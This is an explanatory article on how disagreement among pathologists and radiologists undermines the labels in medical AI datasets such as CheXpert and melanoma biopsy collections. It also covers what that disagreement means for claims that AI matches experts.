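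In another case the labels conflicted. A chatbot had answered that Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne infection, can cause long-term fatigue and dizziness in teenagers. The fact-checker searched the websites of major hospitals, found a list of complications that did not include fatigue, and concluded that the chatbot had made up the claim. The medical expert judged the answer correct, as a possible complication for some people. A short list on a hospital's website is weak evidence that a complication never occurs, but the expert cited no source.

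## Skin biopsies read twice by the same pathologists

The two X-ray panels showed how much experts differ from one another. *Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations* (Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues, 2017) also tested whether pathologists, doctors who diagnose disease from tissue, agree with their own earlier readings of skin biopsies. Joann Elmore had a personal reason to study this, because three pathologists had given three different diagnoses for a biopsy of her own skin, ranging from harmless to invasive melanoma, a dangerous cancer of the pigment cells.

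The team collected 240 biopsies of moles and melanomas, chose one glass slide for each, and divided the slides into five sets of 48. In the first phase, 187 pathologists from ten US states each read one set, so 36 to 39 people examined each slide. At least eight months later, 118 of them reread either all 48 of their slides or 36 of them, in a new random order. Nobody told them they had seen the cases before.

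The participants could choose from 56 diagnostic terms, and together they used an average of ten different terms per slide. Some of these differences were only in wording, so Elmore and colleagues grouped the terms into five classes by the treatment usually suggested. The table shows how often a second reading put a slide in the same class as the first.

| Class | Typical diagnosis | Suggested treatment | Same pathologist, 8+ months later | Another pathologist |
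|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Ordinary or mildly abnormal mole | None | 77% | 71% |
| II | Moderately abnormal mole | Cut out a further margin of under 5 mm | 35% | 25% |
| III | Severely abnormal mole, or melanoma in situ (confined to the outer layer of the skin) | Margin of 5 mm to 1 cm | 60% | 45% |
| IV | Thin invasive melanoma | Margin of at least 1 cm | 63% | 46% |
| V | Thicker invasive melanoma | Margin of at least 1 cm, possibly lymph node biopsy and drugs | 83% | 77% |
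| All | | | 67% | 55% |

Pathologists agreed with themselves more than with their colleagues in every class, with an average kappa of 0.57 compared with 0.42. They still changed the class on a third of the slides. Most changes were to a neighbouring class, but 31 of the 5,112 pairs of readings went from one end of the scale to the other.

### Why the middle classes fare worst

*Molecular Biomarkers for Melanoma Screening, Diagnosis and Prognosis* explains that moles and melanomas lie on a continuous range from harmless to malignant. The five classes divide that range. On a second reading, pathologists can only move a class I slide up, but they can move a class II slide either way. Of the 644 slides they first put in class II, they later moved 170 down to class I, 182 up to class III, and 65 up to the two classes of invasive melanoma.

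Pathologists also used class II less than any other class, so they would repeat it less often by chance, but it still had the lowest repeat agreement after a correction for that. Elmore and colleagues suspect the categories are at fault, because experts tend to develop a classification from textbook cases and others then apply it to every case a laboratory receives. Participants got no standard definitions, so each had to decide where "moderate" abnormality began. They also had only one slide per patient and could not order special stains or ask a colleague, though they might in practice.

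The study also reports "accuracy", meaning agreement with a consensus of three specialists. It was 92% for class I and 72% for class V, but only 25%, 40% and 43% for classes II, III and IV. When participants disagreed with the consensus, they usually chose a milder class. Of their readings of cases the specialists put in class II, 63% were class I. Ordinary pathologists may miss warning signs, or specialists in melanoma may see it too readily. It is impossible to tell which from the slides, and Elmore and colleagues acknowledge that no biological reference standard exists.

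Most biopsies in routine practice are easy to diagnose. About 83% of those in one large US health plan were class I. With that mix, the specialists would confirm an estimated 83% of all diagnoses, but only 26% of those in class II, 35% in class III and 51% in class IV. A dataset drawn from routine practice could therefore have a respectable overall error rate even if a specialist panel would reject most of its class II and III labels.

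### Hiding repeated cases in the sequence

A labelling project can measure how much its experts disagree with themselves, without a second study, by repeating old cases unannounced among new ones. Campagner and Cabitza (2020), in *Introducing New Measures of Inter- and Intra-Rater Agreement*, did this with the 13 radiologists who labelled the knee scans, choosing two fairly difficult scans and showing each scan six times.

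If a radiologist calls a repeated scan abnormal on a share $d$ of its showings, Campagner and Cabitza define self-agreement as

$$d^2 + (1-d)^2$$

A radiologist who gives the same answer all six times scores 1, and one who gives each of the two answers three times scores 0.5, the lowest possible score. The radiologists averaged 0.58 on the first scan and 0.51 on the second. The highest individual scores were 0.72 (a 5–1 split) on the first and 0.56 (a 4–2 split) on the second, so none of the 13 gave the same answer all six times for either scan.

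Someone who tossed a coin for each answer would average 0.58, so the radiologists' consistency on the first scan was about what chance would produce. The result for the second scan is stranger, because random answers would rarely divide so evenly for so many readers. The experiment used only two scans, both picked for difficulty, so it shows that specialists can waver badly on a hard case but not how often they do so on ordinary ones. Campagner and Cabitza nevertheless used these figures to discount the panel's agreement on all 417 scans, which is a large correction to base on two scans. On their measure the panel scored 0.46, when the same answers from perfectly self-consistent radiologists would have scored 0.82.

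A random sample of repeats would be more informative and need not be large. If an expert gives matching answers on 82 of 100 repeated cases, the margin of error is about plus or minus 7 or 8 percentage points. Asking experts how confident they feel is not a good substitute. Campagner and Cabitza found only a weak correlation (0.22) between confidence and self-agreement, which could easily be due to chance.

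The right interval between readings is harder to choose. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2023) reviewed studies in which people labelled text, and found two that compared different intervals. In both, self-agreement fell as the interval grew. After a few minutes a reader may remember the earlier answer, but after a year the reader may have learned something or changed their standards. For *MultiOrg* (2024), a dataset of organoids (miniature tissues grown in a laboratory), two annotators relabelled the test images later. One of them had changed working setup and treated overlapping clumps differently the second time. Some of the changes also seem to have been corrections rather than inconsistency, because the annotators removed machine-made suggestions that they had earlier left in.

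Few datasets let researchers check whether experts agree with themselves. Abercrombie and colleagues found only 56 publications reporting self-agreement among the more than 80,000 in the main archive of language-processing research. One reason is surely money, since a repeated reading takes an expert's time without adding a new case. Logistics can also be an obstacle. Elmore and colleagues had one set of glass slides for each group of cases, so pathologists had to take turns, and data collection took more than three years. Digital images remove that obstacle, but many published datasets keep only the final label.

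*Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025) describes a melanoma dataset intended for AI research. In a single round, eight experts with a median of 34 years' experience read 792 suspicious lesions from German hospitals. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions, but on only 10 of the 73 labelled melanoma in situ. For 72 lesions no diagnosis had a majority, so the most experienced pathologist decided.

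That pathologist also diagnosed invasive melanoma more often, and melanoma in situ less often, than anyone else on the panel. Of the 72 deciding votes, 37 were for invasive melanoma, and these account for a third of the dataset's labels for the thinnest invasive tumours. Haggenmüller and colleagues report no repeat readings, so we don't know how many of those 37 labels the same pathologist would give again.

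### What self-disagreement does to a model's score

Suppose an expert has a settled view of every case, the answer they would give most often if they could read it afresh many times. Each actual reading of a yes-or-no question matches that view 90% of the time, independently of the others. Two readings agree if both match the settled view or both depart from it, which happens with probability

$$0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$$

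Suppose a model has learned the expert's settled view perfectly. It scores 90% when tested against single readings by this expert, because one stored label in ten is a slip. We should not expect any change to the model to raise that score.

A second reading by the expert matches the first only 82% of the time, so the model appears to beat the expert by eight points at reproducing the expert's own labels. The model's whole advantage comes from giving the same answer every time, and its judgement about the patient is no better.

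With 82% self-agreement, the limit can be lower than 90% if the expert's slips are concentrated in hard cases. Suppose the expert always gives the same answer on 64% of cases and in effect tosses a coin on the other 36%. Two readings still agree 82% of the time, but the best possible model also scores only 82%. In general the limit lies between these two figures, and finding it requires knowing how the slips are spread across cases.

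In Elmore's data, if classes IV and V count as "invasive melanoma" and the rest as "not invasive", pathologists changed their answer on 614 of 5,112 slides, or 12%. They agreed with themselves on the other 88%, so by a rough calculation, a model that had learned each pathologist's settled view would score between 88% and about 94% against single readings. The study included many more difficult cases than ordinary practice does, so the limit for routine biopsies would probably be higher. Disagreement between experts limits the score further, which matters for claims that AI matches radiologists.

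Repeated readings raise the limit. In the 90% example, a majority of three readings by the same expert would match the expert's settled view 97.2% of the time. A method called disagreement deconvolution estimates each annotator's stable opinion and scores the model against each one. According to *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023), it sharply lowered the reported performance of some models. Removing an expert's slips raises a model's score, but scoring the model against each person rather than the majority brings back the disagreements that the vote had hidden.

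Abercrombie and colleagues hoped that self-agreement would also reveal why people disagree. If annotators contradict one another but each is consistent, they probably hold different views, whereas if they also contradict themselves, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult. To test this, they had 16 people label 200 short texts that earlier annotators had disputed, then label them again two weeks later. People repeated their own answers 74% of the time. But when two researchers sorted the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, their categories did not predict the pattern of agreement, and the researchers often disagreed about the categories. So the low figures for class II are consistent with those slides being intrinsically ambiguous, but don't establish that they are.

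### What a patient needs to know

Even if a pathologist gave the same answer every time, that answer would describe only how the cells looked at one moment. Doctors and patients want to know whether a tumour will cause symptoms or death if they leave it alone. In *Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem* (*New England Journal of Medicine*, 2019), Adamson and Welch argue that this mismatch leaves early cancer without a gold standard.

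A model trained on pathologists' labels learns to recognise that appearance. Adamson and Welch expect such models to be more consistent than people, but they warn, in a passage quoted by Healthcare IT News, that the diagnoses "won't necessarily be closer to the truth". In the worked example above, the diagnoses are more consistent but no closer to the truth.

Their main worry is overdiagnosis, the detection of something that meets the pathological definition of cancer but would never have harmed the patient. Suppose every pathologist would call the same 100 lesions melanoma in situ, but only 40 would eventually have become dangerous. A model that flags all 100 gets a perfect score, and 60 people have surgery and a cancer diagnosis they did not need. A second opinion would not have spared them, because nobody misread a slide. Haggenmüller and colleagues use "overdiagnosis" more loosely, for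 diagnoses more serious than the panel's. A better panel can catch those, but it would still call the 60 harmless lesions melanoma in situ.

Adamson and Welch think AI could make the problem worse. Software reads slides quickly and cheaply, so doctors may take more biopsies and find more of these harmless cancers. The same could happen one step earlier, when doctors decide what to biopsy. *Dermoscopy and the Early Melanoma Concept* argues that the lighted magnifiers dermatologists already use lead them to remove more lesions that meet the criteria for melanoma but may be harmless.

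It is uncertain how much melanoma is overdiagnosed, because the evidence comes mostly from whole populations. Diagnoses of early melanoma have risen steeply while deaths have stayed fairly stable. *Overdiagnosis of Melanoma In Situ* argues that if every melanoma in situ would become dangerous, removing so many more of them should have reduced advanced disease and deaths more clearly. The review acknowledges that this is not direct proof, because if dangerous melanoma were also becoming more common, early removal might be saving lives while total deaths stayed level. Haggenmüller and colleagues do attribute most of the rise to ultraviolet exposure.

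David Elder, one of the three specialists whose consensus served as the reference in Elmore's study, has come to accept the overdiagnosis view. Elder (2024), in *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era*, observes that decades of effort to catch melanoma early have changed mortality little or not at all, and concludes that many of the growths caught this way may not be true malignancies. He doubts that the label means what doctors took it to mean, but he does not say that he misread the slides.

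### A third category for disputed lesions

Adamson and Welch propose recording the disagreement between pathologists instead of settling it by vote. In the Miami Herald's *Using artificial intelligence to diagnose cancer could mean unnecessary treatment*, they suggest that a diverse panel of pathologists read every biopsy used for training. The label would be "cancer" or "not cancer" if the whole panel agreed, and a third category if it did not. A model could then learn to recognise disputed lesions. Doctors might examine these more closely or treat them less aggressively, and researchers could study what happens to the patients.

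They also think a patient should be more hopeful if pathologists disagree about an early cancer than if all of them find it obvious. This is plausible, since obvious cancers tend to be advanced, but confirming it requires follow-up data on patients' outcomes.

The size of the third category depends heavily on the size of the panel. Suppose each pathologist, independently, has a 95% chance of calling a certain lesion cancer. A panel of three would be unanimous 86% of the time and a panel of eight only 66%, so the lesion is more likely to count as disputed when more people look at it. In Haggenmüller's dataset, where eight experts chose among four diagnoses, a unanimity rule would have put 46.5% of lesions in the disputed category. The same panel might also dispute different lesions a year later, because pathologists sometimes disagree with their own earlier readings. Storing the number of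 votes for each diagnosis would avoid an all-or-nothing rule. According to Health Imaging's *Machine learning's success may depend on addressing 'gray areas' of cancer diagnosis*, Adamson and Welch acknowledge that three categories may be too few for prostate cancer, which pathologists grade on a finer scale.

Other researchers would rather reduce the disagreement. Haggenmüller and colleagues recommend at least two pathologists per case and more use of special stains and molecular tests, and Elmore's team also hoped for molecular markers. These measures could make diagnoses more consistent, and a marker that tracked a tumour's biology might do more than that. But *Defensive medicine in dermatological practice* reports that molecular tests do not always settle difficult borderline cases. A test validated only against pathologists' diagnoses also inherits whatever is wrong with them.

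### Labels from what happened later

Another way to avoid relying on the pathologist's opinion is to train a model on what happened to the patients. Andrew, Combalia and colleagues did this in *Multimodal AI and tumour microenvironment integration predicts metastasis in cutaneous melanoma* (2025), using more than 3,500 slides from six groups of patients whose melanoma had not yet spread. Their model, MelanoMAP, combines slide images with facts such as the patient's age and the tumour's depth, and predicts how soon the cancer will return.

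They scored MelanoMAP with the C-index, which is roughly the chance that, of two patients, the model gives the higher risk to the one who relapses first. Random guessing would score 0.5. On patients from a group the model had not been trained on, MelanoMAP scored 0.82, while the features used in standard staging scored 0.66. Most of the gain came from using more clinical information. A version without the images scored 0.80, and the difference from 0.82 could easily be chance. The images alone scored 0.64. Adding the images did make the predicted probabilities somewhat more accurate.

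These results count partly against a strong reading of Adamson and Welch. A tumour's depth and its number of dividing cells are also static observations, and they help a good deal in predicting outcomes. But static observations can't predict an individual's outcome with certainty. MelanoMAP rated half of the patients high-risk, and about 84% of the high-risk patients in the unseen group were still free of recurrence after five years.

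*A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* describes a similar test on photographs of the skin. Its model, PanDerm, used images from 370 patients with invasive melanoma to predict which tumours would spread. Given one tumour that spread and one that did not, it rated the one that spread as higher risk 96% of the time. But *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes*, a review of AI in cancer pathology, finds that studies predicting outcomes from slides vary more than those on detection and mostly use old records.

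Recurrence is closer to what patients care about than a pathologist's label, but it is not the target that Adamson and Welch describe. Every patient in these two studies already had a diagnosis of invasive melanoma, so the studies leave out the moles and in situ lesions on which pathologists disagree most. The slides for MelanoMAP also came from tumours that surgeons had removed. If a patient never relapses, the surgery may have saved them or the tumour may never have been a threat, and the dataset records the same outcome in both cases. Bail decisions hide outcomes in a similar way, because a court that detains someone never learns what they would have done if released.

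Doctors would have to leave some lesions in place and watch them to tell the two kinds of patient apart, which would be hard to justify for an obvious melanoma. It may be easier to justify for lesions that a panel disputes, if the patients consent and doctors check them often. The third category could help identify those patients, whether or not it is a good label for training a model.

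## A public chest X-ray dataset and claims that AI matches radiologists

Panels are expensive and follow-up takes years, so the labels in the largest medical datasets usually come from documents that hospitals already have. CheXpert, which a Stanford team released in 2019, contains 224,316 chest X-rays of 65,240 patients. Reading each X-ray three more times would have meant more than 670,000 new readings. Instead, the team wrote software to extract labels from the report a radiologist had already written on each examination as part of the patient's care.

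The team also had radiologists label a test set of 500 examinations directly from the images, and researchers have since used that set to support claims that AI matches radiologists. A model trained on CheXpert therefore learns from one kind of label and is tested on another.

### Labels from written reports

*CheXpert* (Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues, 2019) describes the software as a set of hand-written rules. It searches the report's "impression", a short summary of the main findings, for phrases that radiologists had listed for 14 labels. Twelve of these are abnormalities, and the other two are "no finding" and "support devices", such as tubes and pacemakers. The program then classifies "no evidence of edema" as negative, "may represent edema" as uncertain, and any mention that triggers no rule as positive. It checks for expressions of doubt first, because a phrase like "cannot exclude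 pneumothorax" contains the word "exclude", which normally signals a negative. If the impression never mentions a finding, the program leaves the label blank, and developers usually treat a blank as a negative.

To check the program, two radiologists labelled 1,000 reports by hand. The program was very good at spotting mentions of findings and less good at recognising doubt. This check compares the program's labels with the reports, so it can't show whether a report describes everything on the film.

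These reports often express doubt. For consolidation, 12.8% of the training examinations have an uncertain label and only 6.8% a positive one. Irvin and colleagues tried counting uncertain labels as positive, counting them as negative, ignoring them and treating them as a third class. Counting them as positive worked best for atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) but worst for consolidation, although the differences for consolidation could be due to chance. Radiologists often write that a shadow may be "atelectasis versus consolidation", which makes both labels uncertain. The radiologists who read the images often decided that such cases were atelectasis.

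### The first comparison with radiologists

Eight radiologists independently read the 500 test examinations. The majority vote of five became the reference label, and the other three were compared with the model. Neither the radiologists nor the model saw the patients' histories or earlier films.

The model outputs a probability, so its developers can trade missed findings against false alarms by moving the cut-off. For an enlarged heart, edema and pleural effusion, its trade-offs were better than those of all three radiologists. It beat two of the three on consolidation and none on atelectasis. But it did not beat their majority vote on any finding where it had beaten them individually. Irvin and colleagues ran no test of statistical significance and acknowledge that radiologists do worse without the patient's history.

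On the test films, the model mostly did at least as well as the labels the software extracted from those films' reports. This is possible because errors that vary from report to report partly cancel out over many thousands of training films, although errors shared by most reports do not.

### Why a report and its X-ray get different labels

In *VisualCheXbert*, Jain, Smit and colleagues (2021) compared the two kinds of label without using the software. A radiologist labelled the impressions of the 500 test reports without seeing the films, and the team compared these labels with the majority vote of the five radiologists who had seen only the films. The average kappa across eight labels was 0.43 when every uncertain answer was counted as agreeing with the vote, and 0.31 when every one was counted as disagreeing.

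| Finding | Positive on the film (of 500) | Kappa, best case | Largest mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum (heart and large vessels) | 253 | 0.10 | 223 positive on the film only |
| Enlarged heart | 151 | 0.34 | 101 positive on the film only |
| Lung opacity | 264 | 0.41 | 100 positive on the film only |
| Pleural effusion | 104 | 0.61 | 65 positive in the report only |
| Edema | 78 | 0.49 | 49 positive in the report only |

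Some of the mismatches come from the labelling instructions. The radiologist who labelled the reports was told to mark only the most specific condition, so a report that mentioned an enlarged heart got a blank for the broader category above it. Jain and colleagues think this explains the 223 mismatches in the top row and part of the 100 for lung opacity.

Some enlarged hearts are missing from the labels because radiologists write reports to tell other doctors what matters now. Patients in intensive care have one X-ray after another, and their reports often leave out an enlarged heart unless something important has changed. In another case, the radiologist recorded the enlarged heart in the detailed "findings" section but not in the impression, which is the only part the software uses. The software marked an enlarged heart in 12% of the training examinations, while the panel saw one in 30%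 of the test examinations. The two samples differ somewhat, but a model trained with blanks as negatives must have been trained on many enlarged hearts labelled as normal.

For edema and effusion, the reports contain findings that the panel did not see on the film. One report's impression begins with "decreased pulmonary edema". The radiologist who wrote it knew from earlier images that the patient had fluid in the lungs and judged that some remained. The panel had only one film, and the remaining fluid was too faint on it to count as edema.

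Neither kind of label is always closer to the truth about the patient. The film is better evidence for an enlarged heart that the report doesn't mention, but the report may be better evidence for edema that is fading. Some mismatches are simply mistakes. A radiologist who reviewed them found that one report had missed a pleural effusion.

Jain and colleagues trained VisualCheXbert to predict from a report's impression what a radiologist would see on the X-ray, using labels that another model generated from the images. Its labels agreed with the panel's better than those of radiologists who labelled the reports. One likely reason is that it can learn which wording tends to accompany an enlarged heart, even in reports that never mention the heart. Its labels are useful guesses, but when a report doesn't mention the heart, they don't record anyone's judgement of that patient's heart.

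### The 2025 audit

In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025), two radiologists checked the labels of 120 films from CheXpert and 120 from MIMIC-CXR, a Boston hospital's collection labelled by the same software. For each film, each radiologist either accepted the dataset's label or proposed another. One radiologist accepted 49% of the CheXpert labels and the other 50%. For MIMIC-CXR, the figures were 52% and 59%.

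They accepted 75–85% of the "no finding" labels, but only 15–45% of the pneumonia labels and 20–40% of the pneumothorax labels. Rafferty and Rajan then went back to the written reports. In CheXpert, at least one radiologist had rejected the label on 70 films. The report supported the radiologist's alternative in 64 of these and the dataset's label in five. So the reports were often right and the software had misread them. One MIMIC-CXR report stated that there was no consolidation "to suggest pneumonia", but the software labelled the film "pneumonia".

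The audit took 20 films for each of six labels, so rare labels with many errors counted as much as common ones with few. It therefore doesn't show that half of all CheXpert labels are wrong. Weighting the labels by how often they occur in the balanced subsets that Rafferty and Rajan prepared for their other experiments raises acceptance to about 69% and 73% for MIMIC-CXR, but only to 55% and 57% for CheXpert. The pair also renamed the datasets' "lung lesion" label "lung cancer". The radiologists accepted only 15–40% of these labels, and some of the rejected ones may have been correct under the original name.

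The radiologists also disagreed with each other on about a fifth of the films. In 21 of the 23 disagreements in CheXpert, one radiologist accepted the abnormality while the other saw nothing or could not make it out, so no labelling software could have matched both.

Researchers still use these labels to test recent models. *HalluCXR* (2026) measured how often models including OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash invent or omit findings on 856 MIMIC-CXR films. It used the software's labels as ground truth, supplemented by the original reports. If a report leaves out an enlarged heart, a model that correctly mentions the finding could be marked as having invented it.

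### What score an expert should expect

CheXpert's test labels avoid the software's errors because radiologists read the films. But those radiologists disagreed, which affects every score measured against their labels. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculated the size of this effect in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*.

Suppose a majority of radiologists gives the reference label, and any similarly trained radiologist sides with that majority with probability $p$. On each film, another radiologist gets one point with probability $p$ and no points with probability $1-p$, so the expected score is

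$$p \times 1 + (1-p) \times 0 = p$$

Averaged over many films, the radiologist's expected accuracy is also $p$. If the panel split 3–2 on every film, the estimate of $p$ is 0.6, and a competent radiologist would score about 60% on average. The radiologist's chance of scoring 80% or more on 100 such films is about 1 in 60,000. Tossing a coin would score 50% on average, only ten points less than the radiologist.

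Many papers report the F1 score instead of accuracy, because accuracy can look good when a finding is rare. F1 combines precision (the share of positive calls that are correct) with recall (the share of positive films that the reader finds). In terms of true positives (TP), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN),

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Suppose a share $m$ of $N$ films is positive according to the majority. The expert correctly calls $mNp$ of them positive, on average, and makes $N(1-p)$ errors of both kinds together. Putting these expected counts into the formula and cancelling $N$ gives

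$$F_1 \approx \frac{2mp}{2mp + 1 - p}$$

If 10 of 1,000 films are positive, an expert who sides with the majority 90% of the time finds 9 of the 10 and wrongly flags 99 of the 990 negative films. Accuracy is 90%, but only 9 of the 108 positive calls are correct, and F1 is 18 / (18 + 100) = 0.15. If 500 of the films were positive, the same expert would have an F1 of 0.90. An F1 score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how common the finding is. Radiologists agree more often on clearly normal films than on abnormal ones, so real scores for rare findings are usually better than this. Elangovan and colleagues also give a version of the formula for groups of films with different values of $p$.

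### Clear films and disputed films

Elangovan and colleagues tested the argument on CheXpert's 500 test examinations. They compared the three spare radiologists with GPT-5.1 and with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 and Gemini 3.1. They showed each model an X-ray and asked whether the patient had a given condition. They then grouped the X-rays by how the five labellers had voted.

The radiologists scored about as predicted. Across the findings, they averaged 63% where the labellers had split 3–2 and 95% where all five agreed. The table gives the results for two findings, with the three radiologists' scores averaged.

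| Finding | Labellers' vote | Films | Positive films | F1, radiologists | F1, Gemini 3 | Accuracy, radiologists | Accuracy, Gemini 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | 3–2 | 142 | 72 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 66% | 63% |
| | 4–1 | 196 | 73 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 79% | 72% |
| | 5–0 | 162 | 6 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 98% | 91% |
| | All | 500 | 151 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 81% | 75% |
| Support devices | 3–2 | 50 | 29 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 67% | 62% |
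| | 4–1 | 105 | 74 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 90% | 77% |
| | 5–0 | 345 | 158 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 98% | 72% |
| | All | 500 | 261 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 93% | 72% |

On all 500 films, Gemini 3 seems almost as good as a radiologist at recognising an enlarged heart, with an F1 score only 0.02 lower. On the films where all five labellers agreed, the gap widens to 0.35.

Pooling clear and disputed films hides such a gap because skill makes little difference on the disputed ones. Suppose an expert is right on 97% of clear films and a weaker model on 80%, while both match the majority on 60% of disputed films. The expert leads by 17 points if every film is clear, but by less than 6 points if two-thirds are disputed. The labellers disagreed about the heart on 338 of the 500 films, or roughly two-thirds.

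Elangovan and colleagues suspect that this has affected earlier claims of human parity. They cite work that reported expert-level performance on CheXpert because a model's F1 averaged 0.60 across five findings, against 0.62 for radiologists. They did not regroup that model's answers, so they give a reason to doubt the claim but do not refute it. Pooling can also make comparisons between models misleading. Gemini 2.5 Pro appeared better than Gemini 3 on the 3–2 films but was worse on the unanimous ones.

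The result for enlarged hearts is weaker than it looks because only six of the 162 unanimous films were positive. The published figures imply that Gemini 3 found four of the six and raised 13 false alarms on the other 156. If it had found one more, its F1 would have been 0.42 instead of 0.35. The accuracy gap was 7 points on the unanimous films and 6 points overall, so pooling the films barely changed it. Gemini 3 made about 15 errors on the unanimous films while a typical radiologist made about three, which is stronger evidence that the model was worse at clear cases.

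The results for support devices are more reliable, since 158 of the unanimous films were positive. Radiologists scored 0.98 and Gemini 3 scored 0.76. Here Gemini 3's weakness also showed in the pooled scores, because the labellers agreed on most films.

F1 also rewards readers who say "yes" often. On the 142 films where the labellers split 3–2 over the heart, a program that always answered "yes" would have an F1 of 0.67, the same as Gemini 3 and higher than the radiologists. On the 50 disputed films for support devices, it would score 0.73, just above the radiologists' 0.72. Gemini 3 did answer "yes" too readily. The figures imply that it reported a device on about half of the unanimous films that had none. So a model with a higher F1 than radiologists on disputed films may simply be more inclined to report the finding.

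### Whether disagreement caps a model's score

Elangovan and colleagues conclude that on films with $p$ near 0.6, any classifier, human or machine, should score about 60%. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) similarly proposed that agreement between annotators is roughly an upper bound on a model's score.

Disagreement limits a model too, but the limit is higher than for a single expert. The derivation describes a reader whose answers vary as experts' answers do, whereas a model can give the more popular answer every time. Suppose 60% of all radiologists would call a certain kind of film positive. A panel of five will then label such films positive 68% of the time. Another radiologist, who calls 60% of them positive, matches the panel on 54%. A model that labels them all positive matches on 68%, without any more information about the patients. Similarly, a consistent model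 can reproduce a pathologist's labels better than the pathologist can.

Elangovan and colleagues discuss simulations by Richie and colleagues in which models scored 67% and humans 57%, and reply that chance could produce such a gap. Chance could do so with 100 films, but consistently favoring the majority's answer would produce a gap with any number of films.

A model can also exceed the usual level of agreement between experts by learning the habits of one group of labellers. Experts agree on roughly 82–88% of recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEGs). According to *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024), this range did not limit models on a collection labelled by a single team, but on another collection the models' scores only approached the top of the range.

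This makes some claims of superhuman performance hard to interpret. *Discrepancy Ratio*, by Daks, Lovchinsky and colleagues, proposes comparing a model with individual annotators while allowing for how much the annotators disagree with each other. By this measure, their models for two medical imaging tasks beat the best human experts in the data. But a model that has learned to answer near the middle of expert opinion will agree with most experts more than they agree with one another, whether or not it is more often right about the patient.

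### How far the argument holds

The formula for expected accuracy assumes that a new radiologist behaves like the ones who made the labels. The scores of 63% and 95% suggest that this is roughly true for CheXpert, where the three radiologists tested had no part in the labels. A second test, on about 200,000 mammograms, is much weaker evidence. It had no separate reader to test, so Elangovan and colleagues simulated one by drawing answers at random from the readings that had set the labels, which guaranteed that the simulated reader would be right wherever the original readers agreed.

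They also assume that a reader's answer on one film doesn't affect the next. But radiologists have habits that affect many films in the same direction, such as calling a heart enlarged more readily than their colleagues do. On the 3–2 films, the three radiologists' accuracy varied little (a standard deviation of 3 points), while their F1 scores varied more (0.10). We would expect this if they differed mainly in how readily they said "yes".

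Five readings give only a rough estimate of $p$. If 80% of all radiologists would call a film positive, a panel of five is unanimous about it 33% of the time and splits 3–2 about 26% of the time. Similar films can therefore end up among the clear cases or the most disputed ones by chance. The estimate also can't fall below 0.6, even if radiologists as a whole are evenly split, because the closest vote five people can have is 3–2.

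The most serious limitation is that the majority label counts as correct, although even a unanimous panel can be wrong. When radiologists disagree about a film, a better measurement, such as an ultrasound scan, may still show that the patient's heart is clearly enlarged or clearly normal. If a model had learned to recognise subtle disease that radiologists miss, the advantage would matter most on disputed films, but comparing the model with the panel's vote could not reveal it. Good performance on unanimous films is a sensible minimum requirement, but it is weak evidence of how well a model would do on the difficult patients for whom doctors might most want help.

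Elangovan and colleagues recommend collecting several readings of each case when experts' scores are low, and reporting results separately for each level of agreement, along with the number of films and the share of positives. For yes-or-no questions, they advise against judging a model by its pooled score alone when that score is below 80%. The recommendations are good, and the six positive films in their example show why the counts should be reported.

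Companies have released stronger models since this test, and their gap on clear films may well be smaller, but the problems with the labels remain. *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (June 2026) compared AI systems with three radiologists on 80 films that all showed the finding in question, so the correct answer was always "yes". The radiologists agreed only weakly, with a kappa of 0.27. They scored 81%, 59% and 74%, and their majority vote scored 76%. A program that received only text, without the X-rays, scored 84%, a difference from the majority vote that could easily be chance. One image-reading model, LLaVA-Med-7B, scored 100%, as would any program that always answered "yes".

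## Skin photographs labelled with probabilities instead of one diagnosis

A majority vote hides how closely a panel was divided, and models are then scored as if every label were certain. In *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (2023; journal version 2025), Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, most of them at Google or Google DeepMind, developed a way to include the panel's uncertainty in the score. They tested it on skin photographs for which each dermatologist could name several possible diagnoses, so the data show both how unsure each expert was and how much the experts disagreed.

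Medical assistants at 17 sites in California and Hawaii had taken the photographs with ordinary digital cameras. At least three dermatologists looked at each of the 16,225 cases, chose one or more conditions from a standard list and rated their confidence in each. Because one dermatologist's "4 out of 5" may mean less than another's, the researchers used the ratings only to rank each dermatologist's choices into a list, which doctors call a differential diagnosis. The researchers merged similar terms, which left 419 possible conditions.

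### From six lists to one label

Six dermatologists gave these lists for one of the cases:

| Dermatologist | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pyogenic granuloma | Hemangioma | Melanoma |
| 2 | Angiokeratoma | Atypical mole | |
| 3 | Hemangioma | Ordinary mole, melanoma, bruising (tied) | |
| 4 | Hemangioma, melanoma, skin tag (tied) | | |
| 5 | Melanoma | | |
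| 6 | Hemangioma | Melanoma | Ordinary mole |

A hemangioma is a harmless growth of blood vessels, while a melanoma is a cancer. The usual way to combine dermatologists' ranked lists gives 1 point to a first choice, 1/2 to a second and 1/3 to a third, and tied conditions share the points for their place. In this case, hemangioma gets 1/2 + 1 + 1/3 + 1 = 2.83 points and melanoma gets 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/3 + 1 + 1/2 = 2.33. Dividing by the total of 8.67 points gives hemangioma 33% and melanoma 27%. Earlier evaluations kept only the top condition, so the reference label would be "hemangioma", although five of the six dermatologists listed melanoma and only four listed hemangioma.

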